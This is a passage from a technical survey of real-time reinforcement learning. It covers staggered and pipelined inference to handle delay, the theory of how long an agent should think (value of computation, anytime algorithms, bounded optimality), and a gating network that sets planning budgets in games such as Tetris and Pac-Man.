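3. If this was longer than any inference so far, it records the new maximum and assigns pauses to the others. With $N$ processes, the one that is $x$ places behind gets a pause of $x/N$ times the increase.
4. If it took less time than the maximum, it waits until the maximum has passed.
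5. It submits the action.

Suppose 12 processes start together with the recorded maximum at zero, and inference always takes 200 milliseconds. After the first round, the maximum is 200 milliseconds. One process continues without pausing, and the other 11 pause for 16.7, 33.3, 50 and so on up to 183.3 milliseconds. From then on, a process finishes every 16.7 milliseconds, which is just under one frame, so every frame gets a chosen action.

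| Processes | Frames between chosen actions | Frames without a chosen action, out of 12 | Age of the observation behind each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 12 frames |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 frames |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 12 frames |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 frames |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 frames |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 12 frames |

Adding processes removes inaction but doesn't change the delay in the last column. Each action still responds to what was on the screen 12 frames earlier, and doubling the processes from 12 to 24 brings no improvement.

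Staggering does shorten the typical reaction time to a sudden event. A single process reads the screen only once every 12 frames, so an event can wait up to 11 frames to be observed. The response takes another 12, for a total of 12 to 23 frames. With 12 staggered processes, one of them reads the screen at every frame, so the reaction always takes 12 frames.

The remaining loss depends on how predictable the environment is over those 12 frames. The delay factor $1 - p_{\text{minimax}}^{12}$ is 0.11 if $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is 0.99 and 0.72 if it is 0.9, so in the ring environment the agent would lose 11% or 72% of its possible reward. At 60 frames per second, a 1% chance of change per frame means a surprise every 1.7 seconds on average, and a 10% chance means six a second. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) gives an example of such a surprise for a robot, an obstacle that moves after the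 observation.

Waiting for the longest inference keeps the actions regular, which makes learning easier. But if a single inference stalled for two seconds, the algorithm would delay every later action by 120 frames and need 120 processes to fill every frame. *SmoothRL* (2026), a method for training robot policies, also holds results that finish early, but it sets the wait to a bound on inference time that the designers estimate.

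A second algorithm spaces the processes by the average inference time, and in the long run they stop waiting. Suppose half of the inferences take 100 milliseconds and half take 300. The first algorithm needs 18 processes and delays every action by 18 frames. The second needs 12, and its delays switch irregularly between 6 and 18 frames. Its actions also arrive at uneven intervals, which makes the learning problem harder. Riemer and colleagues used the first algorithm in their main experiments because their models' inference times varied little.

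Staggering also rules out the standard treatment of fixed delays, which adds the pending actions to the state. When a process reads the screen, the other 11 are still computing the actions that will take effect before its own, so the process cannot take those actions as input.

### Learning in separate processes

Computing an update usually takes longer than choosing an action, so learning between actions slows the agent down even more than inference does. Separate learning processes avoid this delay by updating the network's parameters from stored experience while the inference processes keep acting.

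Several learning processes can each handle part of one large batch and make a single update together, which uses the hardware efficiently but changes the parameters rarely. They can instead make smaller updates in turn, which brings new experience into the policy sooner, but the other processes change the parameters while each one computes its update. Riemer and colleagues use a round-robin scheme from earlier work by Langford and colleagues, who showed that learning still converges if the late updates arrive in order. In tests on the Game Boy, the number of processes needed to learn from every frame grew roughly in proportion to the time per update.

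The regret formula assumes that learning keeps pace with the agent's actions, but more updating is not always better. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied agents that collect data and learn at the same time while the rules of the environment change. Suppose a shop's recommendation program forecasts that a customer's taste will shift at some unknown time. If the program keeps moving its policy towards the forecast, it may recommend the new item too early. Lee and colleagues proved that pausing updates part of the time gives a tighter upper limit on regret than updating continuously, and agents that paused also earned more reward in three test environments. Their result applies to changing environments and to policies trained on a forecast, so it gives no reason to pause in a game with fixed rules, such as Tetris.

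### Games with models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters

Riemer and colleagues tested staggered inference on simulated consoles that kept running at their normal speed. The agents learned with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The default action was to press nothing. In the main tests, all the networks had 15 layers, and the experimenters widened the layers to increase network size from 1 million to 1 billion parameters.

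In one Pokémon Blue task, the agent had to win 295 battles, and in another it had to catch Pokémon in 93 encounters. It had to complete each battle or encounter before moving on. A sequential agent with 100 million parameters acted only once every 70 frames, or about every 1.2 seconds. At that size, an agent that combined staggered inference with separate learning progressed much faster than sequential agents, including one that acted before learning, like Reactive SARSA.

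Staggering gave smaller models only a slight advantage. The sequential agents already acted every 5 frames with 1 million parameters and every 8 with 10 million, and the game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button, so extra actions in that time achieve nothing. At 100 million parameters, the staggered and sequential agents made similar progress per button press. Staggering therefore helped by letting the agent press more buttons per minute, without improving its choices.

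In Tetris, a sequential agent did no better than random play at any model size tested. Staggered agents scored much higher, although their scores fell as the models grew. Mila's blog post on the research attributes this decline to the delay that staggering does not remove.

In the Atari experiments, delay hurt performance more when the game was unpredictable. Agents surpassed human performance in Krull even with a substantial delay, because an agent can learn which action will suit the screen several frames from now. In Boxing, the opponent's moves are highly random, and Riemer and colleagues found it very hard to reach human performance with a delay of only three frames, or 50 milliseconds. The opponent may have moved by the time the agent punches, and acting on every frame does not help if each punch is aimed at an old position.

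For the largest model sizes in Tetris and Atari, the experimenters measured how slow each model was, then trained a 1-million-parameter network with that model's delay and gaps between actions. This isolates the effect of timing but does not show that a billion-parameter network can learn these games from scratch. Initial tests suggested that small networks with added delay performed similarly to the real large ones.

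A billion-parameter model took about 596 frames, or ten seconds, to choose one Game Boy action, so it would need roughly 600 staggered processes to act on every frame. Each process in these experiments had its own processor core. Several processes on one graphics processor (GPU) would have to share its memory and bandwidth, and Riemer and colleagues left the resulting slowdown for later study. They also expect delay to harm skilled play more. Their agents played Pokémon and Tetris far below human level, and acting on an old screen may hurt a mediocre policy less.

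### Shortening the delay inside the network

Staggering treats the network as a single unit with a fixed inference time. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav et al., 2025) instead runs the network's layers in parallel. An ordinary network finishes processing one observation before starting the next, so $N$ layers that each take $\delta$ steps produce one action every $N\delta$ steps. With *pipelining*, each layer starts on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result for the current one. The network then produces an action every $\delta$ steps, although each observation still takes $N\delta$ steps to pass through all the layers.

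*Temporal skip connections* shorten that delay by sending recent observations directly to later layers. In a three-layer network whose layers each take one step, the next action can depend on the observation from one step ago through one layer, from two steps ago through two layers, and from three steps ago through all three. In a maze, all three layers can compute a route from an older observation, because the walls don't move, while the one-layer path tracks the agent's current position.

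Skip connections replace the exponent $\lceil N\delta \rceil$ with $\lceil \delta \rceil$ in the part of the delay bound that depends on the network. If the 200-millisecond network from the earlier example had 12 layers that each took one frame, the delay factor would fall from 0.72 to 0.10 for $p = 0.9$, and from 0.11 to 0.01 for $p = 0.99$. However, the bound accounts only for the age of the information and not for how well a single layer can use it.

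A pipelined agent can also take its own recent actions as input, which staggered processes cannot do. What follows an old observation depends on the actions the policy has chosen since then. If the agent doesn't see those actions, the environment seems to change as the policy changes during training, and it looks random if the policy acts partly at random, even when the environment is deterministic. Including the recent actions removes both effects.

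Anokin and colleagues tested these ideas on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with a five-layer network whose layers each took one step. They averaged the scores below over three training runs.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Freeway | Asterix | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20.8 | 25.9 | 64.7 | 42.0 | 297.5 |
| Layers in sequence | 0.8 | 1.5 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 14.3 |
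| Pipelined | 6.7 | 7.1 | 28.3 | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| Pipelined with skip connections | 17.0 | 16.0 | 50.8 | 13.2 | 73.6 |

The agents in the last three rows also received their latest available action. The sequential row assumes that running the layers in order would be exactly five times slower, which is the best case for pipelining. Adding skip connections to pipelining recovers about 73% of the score still lost to delay in Breakout, but only about 12% in Space Invaders.

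The same agents did better on simulated robots in MuJoCo, where the pipelined network with skip connections often matched an agent with no delay. Part of this success came from repeating actions. On Ant and Hopper, two of the four tasks, the undelayed agent scored higher when it repeated each action, because fewer decisions made learning easier. A delayed agent whose layers take two or three steps also repeats its actions and gets the same benefit, so the undelayed agent without repetition is a weak baseline there. Skip connections also raised scores on Ant without delay. Compared with pipelining alone, they helped on HalfCheetah and Hopper at one step per layer but gave lower average scores on Walker and Ant.

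On HalfCheetah, the undelayed agent scored 11,739, while the agent with skip connections scored 8,037 at one step per layer and 3,375 at four. Anokin and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm was responsible by training a network with skip connections to imitate a policy that scored about 11,000. The imitating network scored only 7,590, about the same as when it was trained directly. This suggests that one layer could not extract enough from the newest observation.

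Pipelining also needs hardware that can run the layers in parallel. On a GPU, it increased the speed of a 100-layer network by 350%. On a 32-core processor, the gain was 6% for 10 layers and at most 1% for more than 20, because coordinating the threads took up the time saved. The agents that learned to play had at most five layers, far fewer than the network with the largest speed-up. The experiments also fixed the time per layer in advance.

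According to the same Mila blog post, staggering and skip connections complement each other because staggering provides an action at every step and skip connections make each action more up to date. The post includes no experiment that combines them.

### What the bounds leave out

The regret bounds show that a slow agent loses at least the stated amount in some worst-case environment, but they do not predict the loss in a given game or on a given robot. Predicting that loss requires measuring how quickly the best action changes and how often it changes in ways the agent cannot foresee. Other agents make this harder to measure. A delay that is harmless against a predictable opponent can hurt performance against an erratic one, as in Boxing, and an opponent that learns may become harder to predict.

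The analysis also treats the default behavior as a fixed loss to avoid. Riemer and colleagues suggest improving the default instead, for example by training it to be cautious. The default could be a small, fast model that learns separately and keeps the system safe while a larger model computes. This would help most in unpredictable environments, where acting at every step on an old state can be dangerous. A car whose large model needs a second to plan a route should still brake at once for a pedestrian.

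The three times in the theory do not depend on the state or the agent's choices. This fits a network that does the same calculation for every input. A model that outputs several actions per inference, as many robot policies do, also fits if each inference takes about the same time. The theory does not fit a planner that searches longer in difficult positions or a language model that writes more reasoning for harder problems, because their inference time depends on the state and is partly under the agent's control.

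## Thinking time as an action: the theory

Search-based planners and language models partly control their own delay, because they can stop computing early or continue. The argument for treating that control as one more action goes like this:

1. Computing takes time.
2. The world changes in that time.
3. So computing changes the state in which the agent will act.
4. Whatever changes that state is a choice with consequences.
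5. So how long to think belongs among the things the agent decides.

### Objections and replies

The argument for treating thinking time as an action requires only that some better decisions take longer to find. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a machine as able to execute only a finite number of instructions in one time step. A large enough table of stored answers would reduce each decision to a lookup, but chess has far too many positions for such a table, and someone would have to compute the entries beforehand. More processors can do more work in the same time only if the work divides into independent parts, and a search often needs the result of one simulation to choose the next.

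Premise 2 fails in a turn-taking environment such as chess without a clock, so a designer has to check whether it holds in each environment. It also holds when nothing moves but delay makes the outcome worse, as in keeping a taxi waiting, one of Russell and Subramanian's examples.

Step 3 compares planning with acting now. Planning does not itself move the ghosts in Pac-Man, which would also move if the program sat idle, but the agent's choice of how long to plan determines which state its action applies to. An immediate action applies to the present state, while an action planned for three frames applies to the state three frames later. An agent can also keep moving by reflex while it plans, as the agents in *Finding the Time to Think* do, so that every frame has a chosen action. The better action found by planning still arrives later, though, and by then the reflex actions have already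 affected the game.

Step 4 is too strong. A network that does the same calculation for every input always takes, say, 20 milliseconds, and the state changes during that time without the agent having chosen anything. The designer set the delay by choosing the size of the network. The premise has to be limited to changes the agent could have avoided, so the conclusion holds only for agents that can stop computing early or continue.

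Even for those agents, the designer could build in one good thinking time, which would work if the same thinking time were best everywhere. A deeper objection is that deciding how long to think also takes time.

### A light that is hard to see

The light from the fixed-delay problem shows how the best thinking time depends on the environment. The light has two colors and switches between them with probability $q$ on every step. Suppose the camera is noisy and the agent has to compute to recognize the color. After $k$ steps of computing, the agent correctly identifies the color the light had at the start with probability $1 - 0.5 \cdot 2^{-k}$. This is 0.5 with no computing, 0.75 after one step and 0.875 after two.

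The agent scores a point if its answer matches the light when the answer takes effect, $k$ steps after the observation. The light then shows its original color with probability $(1 + (1-2q)^k)/2$, as in the noiseless version. The answer matches if the agent read the color correctly and the light is back at its original color, or if the agent misread it and the light now shows the other one. Adding the two cases gives

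$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1 - 2^{-k})\,(1 - 2q)^k}{2}$$

The factor $1 - 2^{-k}$ rises as the agent thinks, and $(1-2q)^k$ falls as the observation ages.

| Steps of computing, $k$ | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.860 | **0.740** |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.932 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.984 | **0.938** | 0.659 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.936 | 0.629 |

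If the light never switches, more thinking is always better. If it switches once in a hundred steps on average, the agent should think for five steps, and if it switches once in ten, for two. Treating $k$ as a continuous quantity and setting the derivative to zero gives the best value directly:

$$k^* = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-2q)}\right)$$

This is about 5.1 for $q = 0.01$ and 2.0 for $q = 0.1$. An agent that always thinks for five steps scores 0.659 with the faster light instead of the 0.740 it could have scored. An agent that always thinks for two steps scores 0.860 with the slower light instead of 0.938.

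These figures count only the step on which the answer takes effect. If the agent keeps using each answer until the next is ready, the best thinking times are still two and five steps, but the average scores drop to about 0.72 and 0.92 because each answer becomes more out of date as it is used. If the agent earns nothing between answers, it should think for only one step in both cases. With the faster light, it would then earn 0.70 per step, compared with 0.74 every two steps if it thought for two. The best thinking time therefore depends on the default action as well as on the speed of the environment.

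### Algorithms that can be interrupted

Economists and statisticians considered how thinking uses up time and other limited resources well before computer scientists built agents that faced this problem. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early artificial intelligence, pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and powers of deliberation. He called the study of such agents *bounded rationality*. He described one strategy, *satisficing*, which means searching until an option is good enough. In an example from *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022), a traveler wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a breakfast. The traveler looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets every condition.

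The statistician I. J. Good distinguished *Type I rationality*, which maximizes expected utility as though thinking used no time or resources, from *Type II rationality*, which maximizes it "taking into account deliberation costs". Neither Good's definition nor Simon's descriptions provide a method for deciding how a robot should use its next five seconds.

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, took up that problem. In their example, a robot by a conveyor belt must recognize objects that appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and push a button to sort each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right. Dean and Boddy call this *time-dependent planning* because the time available for a decision varies from one situation to the next.

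A conventional algorithm is poorly suited to the task because it returns no answer until it finishes. Dean and Boddy proposed *anytime algorithms*, their term for procedures that can stop at any moment and still return an answer, with better answers the longer they run. The program can also suspend and resume them with almost no overhead. Many existing methods already qualify, such as a game program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move found so far. An algorithm's *performance profile* is the curve of answer quality against running time.

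With performance profiles, dividing time between several decisions becomes a scheduling problem. Suppose box A leaves the belt in two seconds and box B in five. The invented figures below are the gains in the probability of sorting each box correctly.

| Box | First second of work | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Dean and Boddy's method plans backward from the end. A has gone by the last three seconds, so the robot spends them on B and gains 0.60. The method then gives the first two seconds to the box that would add most to this plan. B would gain only 0.05 more, so A gets both seconds and gains 0.50, for a total of 1.10. If the robot always worked on the box with the largest immediate gain, it would spend one second on A and four on B, for a total of 1.05. Dean and Boddy show that the backward method comes as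 close to the optimum as desired, if the time slices are short enough and each profile shows diminishing returns.

Their proof assumes that longer deliberation never makes an answer worse, but they acknowledge that observations can go stale. In that case, they suggest making an answer's value depend on both the deliberation time and the age of the data, and choosing when to take sensor readings accordingly. The noisy light is a simple case in which the deliberation time and the age of the data are equal.

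*Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1987) deals with a robot or program that must move before it has found a complete route to its goal. Korf's algorithm, Real-Time A\*, searches a limited distance ahead, takes the most promising step and searches again. To avoid walking back and forth forever, it records at each place it leaves the estimated distance to the goal by the best alternative route. If a robot at a junction estimates 10 steps to the goal by the left corridor and 12 by the right, it goes left and stores 12 for the junction. After one step, turning back would mean a 13-step route, so it continues unless the route ahead now looks longer than 13 steps. Searching farther ahead takes longer but usually produces a shorter walk, and Korf examined this trade-off.

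### The value of computation

The *value of computation* is the expected gain in decision quality from more computing, minus the cost of the time it takes. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for controlling a program while it runs. Let $\alpha$ be the action that looks best now, and $\alpha_S$ the action that will look best after a computation $S$. Then

$$\text{VOC}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\,\bigr] - TC(S)$$

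where $U$ is the utility of each action, judged by what the agent knows after the computation, and $TC(S)$ is the cost of the time. The ideal agent runs the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose a robot estimates that corridor A is worth 10 points and corridor B is worth 8. A closer look at B has a 25% chance of raising its estimate to 14 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 6. The robot would switch to B only in the first case, gaining 4 points, so the expected gain from looking is 1 point. Looking is worthwhile if the robot loses 0.5 points by taking the time, but not if it loses 2. If the look could only change the estimate to 7 or 9, the robot would choose A either way and gain nothing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's chapter on the subject, describes computing as pointless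 in both situations, when it loses more than it gains and when it cannot make a difference.

An agent can rarely calculate the value of every possible sequence of computations, so a common shortcut evaluates each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This single-step assumption can make the agent stop too soon. If two separate checks can each raise corridor B's estimate by at most 1.5 points, neither alone can change the choice, so each has a value of zero. Together they could raise the estimate to 11, which beats A. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions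 to examine.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out the ideal stopping time for an anytime method whose quality after $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-\kappa t}$, which rises quickly and then levels off. Each second of delay costs $c$, as when a doctor's hesitation harms a patient at a steady rate. The agent should stop when the gain from another instant equals its cost, so that

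$$t^* = \frac{\ln(\kappa / c)}{\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, the ideal thinking time is 9.16 seconds. Doubling the delay penalty $c$ reduces the ideal time to 2.23 seconds and lowers the net value from 0.23 to 0.02. If $c$ is at least as large as $\kappa$, the agent should act immediately.

A separate cost of time, whether a fixed $c$ or the function $TC$, is a simplification. It assumes that a delay reduces the value of every action by the same amount. In Pac-Man, waiting three frames can make a left turn fatal and leave a right turn as good as before. *Finding the Time to Think* therefore has no penalty for time and lets the consequences in the game supply the cost. In general form, let $x$ stand for the state of the world together with the agent's unfinished calculation. The agent either acts on what it has worked out or thinks for one more step, during which the default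 action applies:

$$V(x) = \max\Bigl\{\, Q_{\text{act}}(x),\;\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(x, \text{default}) + \gamma\, V(x')\,\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

In the next situation $x'$, the calculation has advanced one step and the world has also changed. The second term minus the first is the value of thinking for another step. This is an ordinary Bellman equation with thinking as one of the actions. It is usually far too large to solve, because $x$ includes the contents of the agent's working memory.

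### Agent functions and agent programs

A policy in the standard loop is a function. Russell and Subramanian define an *agent function* more broadly, as a mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to what it does at that instant:

$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

An *agent program* $l$ is software that produces behavior only when it runs on some machine $M$. The pair implements an agent function, written $\text{Agent}(l, M)$, whose output can be "nothing yet". The same program on a slower machine implements a different function.

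In a turn-taking environment this difference doesn't matter, but in real time the program's score depends on the machine. With the noisy light at $q = 0.1$, a program that does two units of computing, at one unit per step, scores 0.740. On a machine half as fast, the same program needs four steps and scores 0.654, while the best program does only one unit of computing and scores 0.660. Anyone who compared the two programs only by how well they recognize a color would choose the wrong one for the slower machine.

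Some agent functions have no program that can carry them out in time. Russell and Subramanian write $\text{Feasible}(M)$ for the set of functions that some program on machine $M$ can implement. A function is computable if a program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if a program returns that output when it is due. Perfect play in tournament chess is computable by searching to the end of the game, but it is not feasible because the player would run out of time long before the search finished. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program may choose the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long.

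They propose *bounded optimality* as the standard for real agents. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run does better on average over the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it will face:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs for the machine, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on it. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time because $V$ already includes its consequences.

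To show that such programs can be found, they considered a simplified mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. The machine can run several recognition procedures in sequence and use the best answer it has when time runs out. One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

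| Deadline | Best program | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 4 seconds | 2-second procedure | 0.2 |
| Known, 6 seconds | 5-second procedure | 0.5 |
| Known, 8 seconds | 7-second procedure | 0.7 |
| Unknown, equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | 2-second, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 |

If the deadline is known, the best program always consists of only the best procedure that finishes in time. With the unknown deadline, the slowest and most accurate procedure would score only 0.21 on its own, because it finishes in time on 30% of letters.

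A designer who doesn't know the time pressure in advance can still build a good program. Russell and Subramanian's *universal* program runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. It does worst when the deadline arrives just before one of these runs ends. After almost 15 seconds, the 8-second run is unfinished and the agent has only the 4-second answer. Four seconds is still more than a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. The program needs a signal when the deadline arrives. If utility instead falls as time passes, it needs a target quality at which to stop.

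### Deciding how long to decide

The agent also needs time to choose how long to think. Thorstad illustrates the resulting *regress problem* with saving for retirement. At the lowest level, $D_0$, a person chooses how much to save. The person can first choose how to work out the amount, which gives a larger problem, $D_1$. They can also deliberate about how to make that choice, which gives $D_2$, and nothing obvious stops the series. Some theorists look for a limit that includes every level, but Thorstad doubts that such an infinite hierarchy resembles the problem an agent with little time faces.

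Good's Type II rationality, which takes the time spent deliberating into account, is hard to apply even to a single chess move. The ideal deliberation would be the shortest search that ends on the best move, but recognizing that search in advance would require already knowing the move. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

A rule fixed before the agent runs avoids the regress. Korf's Real-Time A\* always commits to one step at a time, while some later algorithms always commit to the whole path they have searched. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* points out that most real-time search algorithms make this choice at design time. Such a rule takes no time to apply, but it cannot adapt to the situation. For example, a rule to think for two steps is ideal for the fast light but loses almost 8 points in 100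 with the slow one.

A stopping rule can also respond to the situation if it takes little enough time to evaluate. Horvitz and Breese include the time needed to evaluate their stopping formula as a constant, which in their example is 0.01 seconds, compared with 9.16 seconds of useful thinking. This works because the formula is short, but someone must already have measured how fast the answers improve and how harmful delay is. For the light, the agent would need to know $q$.

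Where no formula is available, a designer can *compile* the decision by doing the slow reasoning beforehand and storing the result in a form that is quick to use. Russell and Wefald did part of this for game search, and *Finding the Time to Think* trains a small network to make the decision. This stops the regress in practice because the stored policy runs far faster than the planning it controls, but not in principle, because the policy may not be the best one of its size or suit situations outside its training. The time saving also disappears if the planning is itself very short.

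Bounded optimality removes the higher levels by requiring only the best program, whereas Type II rationality requires the best deliberation on each decision. If a program spends time deciding how long to think, that time lowers its score like any other delay, so no higher level is needed to evaluate it. A best program must exist, since a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs. There are $2^{2^{26}}$ of them, however, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best one for chess.

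The work of finding a good program therefore passes to the designer, who also has limited time. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* accepts this and argues that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. The designer can work while the environment is not running, so the regress no longer uses up the agent's time. But the designer needs to know which environments the agent will face, and a program that is best on average for one mixture of environments may be poor for another. Russell and Subramanian also note that a learning agent too small to learn everything about its environment may have no stable best program, and would have to keep rewriting itself.

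A good program can also produce a bad decision. Thorstad's traveler might pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Simon held that behavior is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so by his standard the booking is rational. Thorstad objects that we would then have to judge the method and the choice alike, even though a sensible method may have led to the wrong room.

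## Training agents to decide how long to think

When no formula gives the best thinking time, a designer can train a program to choose it. Researchers have tried this with game-playing programs, which can search longer before they move, and with language models, which can write more reasoning before they act.

*Finding the Time to Think* studies search and tests one agent design on five small games. The agent combines a slow planner with a fast *reflex policy*, and a small network called the *gating policy*, or gate, decides how long the planner runs.

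### The planner

The planner follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network looks at the current state, suggests promising actions and estimates the state's value. A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* then checks those suggestions by playing ahead in a copy of the game. Each simulation begins at the current state, and at every state $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

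$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives that action, and $N$ counts visits to the state and to the action. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the network gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each and $c$ is 1. Left has averaged 0.6 over 20 simulations and right 0.5 over 4. The formula gives 0.72 for left and 0.99 for right, so the next simulation goes right, because right has been tried far fewer times.

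When the search ends, the planner picks the action it tried most often from the starting state. More simulations usually give a better choice but take longer. In 9×9 Go, a planner with 16 simulations per move had an expected score of 0.31 against planners with the other budgets tested, and one with 96 had 0.78. A score of 0.5 means an even match.

The researchers trained a planner for each game and then froze its parameters, so the gate only has to learn when extra search is worth the time.

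### Budgets of one to four frames

Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake run at about nine frames per second in these experiments. At the end of each frame, the game applies whatever action the agent has submitted. The reflex policy, which is the planner's network without the search, ensures that there is always an action to apply. It needs roughly two milliseconds of a 111-millisecond frame. The planner can complete 32 simulations in a frame on an H100, a data-center graphics processor.

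The gate gives the planner a budget $k$ of one, two, three or four frames. If it picks four, the planner runs 128 simulations while the reflex policy plays the first three frames, and the planner's action takes effect on the fourth. Every simulation starts by playing the same three reflex moves, so the planner compares actions in the state where its choice will take effect. With a budget of one frame, the planner's action takes effect without delay, because the game's state changes only at the end of a frame.

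Every budget uses 32 simulations per frame on average. Over four frames, the agent can make four moves with 32 simulations each, or three reflex moves and one move with 128 simulations. Because the total is the same, a difference in score comes from how the agent distributes its computing over time.

Each budget is an option in Sutton, Precup and Singh's sense, an action that lasts several steps, and choosing among them is a semi-MDP. The gate's value function satisfies

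$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k})\Bigr]$$

where the average covers the budgets the gate might pick and what might happen in the game. The sum is the reward the agent collects while the planner runs, and the last term is the discounted value of the state the game has reached by the time the plan has taken effect.

In an invented Pac-Man example, suppose the agent earns 10 points per frame and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With a one-frame budget, it reaches a state worth 500, for a discounted total of 505. With a four-frame budget and no ghost nearby, it earns 39 points on the way and reaches a state worth 520, for a total of 539. If a ghost is close, three frames of reflex moves might leave the agent in a state worth only 400, which lowers the four-frame total to 424 and makes the one-frame budget better.

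The researchers trained the gate with *proximal policy optimization*, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. The gate's inputs are the game's current observation, internal features of the planner's network and the planner's estimate of the state's value.

The gate lets this agent avoid the regress problem in practice. One pass through the gate's small network takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search, so the training setup counts the computation used to choose a budget as zero.

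The gate is quick partly because its choice is limited. It picks from four budgets that the researchers set by hand, and it cannot end a search early. If a ghost turns towards the player one frame into a four-frame search, the agent can only make reflex moves until the search ends.

### Results against fixed budgets

The researchers compared the gate with agents that always use the same budget, over 100 episodes per game.

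| Game | Best fixed budget | Its score | Gate | Gate, in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 | 2,246 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 | 15.18 |

The gate beat the best fixed thinking budget by 65% in Tetris and by 10 to 11% in the other two games. An agent that picked its budgets at random did worse than every fixed budget, so varying the budget only helps if the agent chooses it well.

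The last column shows the gate's score with all its inputs in place, taken from an experiment in which the researchers removed the inputs one at a time. By that measure, the advantage is still 59% in Tetris, but it falls to about 4% in Pac-Man and 2% in Snake. The Tetris result is solid, but the other two advantages are within the range by which the gate's own score varied between tests.

The choice of planner can matter more than the gate. The researchers trained four planners per game, each with a different budget, and tested every planner at every budget. At a two-frame budget in Tetris, the planner trained with one-frame budgets scored at best 85.0, while the planner trained with two-frame budgets reached 11.4. They suggest that training is cleaner when the delay is short. A stronger planner also has a stronger network for the reflex moves, so the game is in a better position when the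 planned action arrives. These tests allowed more simulations per frame than the main experiment, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

In Tetris, the gate used one-frame budgets almost only when the board was nearly empty and any sensible placement would do. On crowded boards it chose two or four frames. It never chose three, although three was the best fixed budget. In Snake, it mostly reacted at once on open boards and planned for three frames when the snake had few safe ways to continue. The share of three-frame plans rose from 3.2% to 13.5% just after the snake ate and grew.

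The researchers summarize this as planning deeply when the state is dangerous, but in Pac-Man the gate did the reverse, reacting within one frame when a ghost was close and using four frames when the nearest ghost was far away. The Tetris and Pac-Man patterns are compatible. A mistake on a crowded Tetris board is serious, but the agent has a few frames to spare, whereas both mistakes and delay are dangerous when a ghost is nearby.

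### Games with a clock

In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while the player thinks, but a clock runs. Each simulation uses one tick, and the reflex policy does nothing while the planner searches. The gate chooses among 2, 8, 32 and 128 simulations per move in Hex, and among 16, 32, 64 and 96 in Go. The total time varied from 300 to 4,100 ticks per game. With 300 ticks, a Hex player has time for only two moves at 128 simulations each, on a board with 121 cells.

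When a player's clock runs out, the reflex policy plays its remaining moves without search. This rule was chosen because a version in which running out of time meant immediate loss turned out to be too easy. The gate could win by being careful with time while its opponents ran out, without playing better Hex.

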